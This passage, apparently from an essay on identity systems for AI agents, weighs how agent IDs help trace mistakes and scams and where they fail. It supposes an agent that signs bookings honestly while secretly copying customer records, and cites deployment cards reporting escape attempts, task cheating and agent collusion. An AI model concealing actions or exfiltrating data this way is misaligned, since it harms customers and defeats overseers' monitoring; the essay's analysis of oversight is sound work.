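IDs should remain most useful for tracing honest mistakes. If a very capable agent misreads a request and books forty rooms, neither its user nor its deployer has much reason to hide its ID, and the agent isn't trying to. Greater capability may make the records more valuable, because an agent that works alone for a week makes far more decisions than anyone can remember. The ID will lead to the right session, although it may be harder to work out why the agent made a particular decision.

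Tracing people who misuse agents will probably get harder. If an agent can steal credentials and spread an operation over several deployers, a scammer no longer needs the technical skill to do so. But the scammer still wants to receive the money, so an ID requirement at the bank can help even if every scam call comes from an agent without an ID, as long as the account holder isn't a student paid to stand in for the scammer.

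IDs are weakest against an agent that conceals its actions. Suppose a02 signs every flight booking correctly but also copies customer records over an unsigned connection. Its ID will be linked to a long list of successful bookings and no incidents, so services may trust it more than they should. Nobody would have a reason to revoke the ID until someone discovered the copying, and revoking it would stop the bookings but not necessarily the copying.

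That discovery has to come from monitoring the agent and the systems it can reach. Hadfield and colleagues propose that AI companies regularly publish "model deployment cards", with figures on escape attempts, cheating on tasks and collusion between agents. If an agent's ID linked to its model's card, a hotel would be able to see that this kind of agent sometimes hides what it does. But the card could include only the attempts the company had noticed, and it wouldn't show whether the agent now asking for a room was making another attempt.
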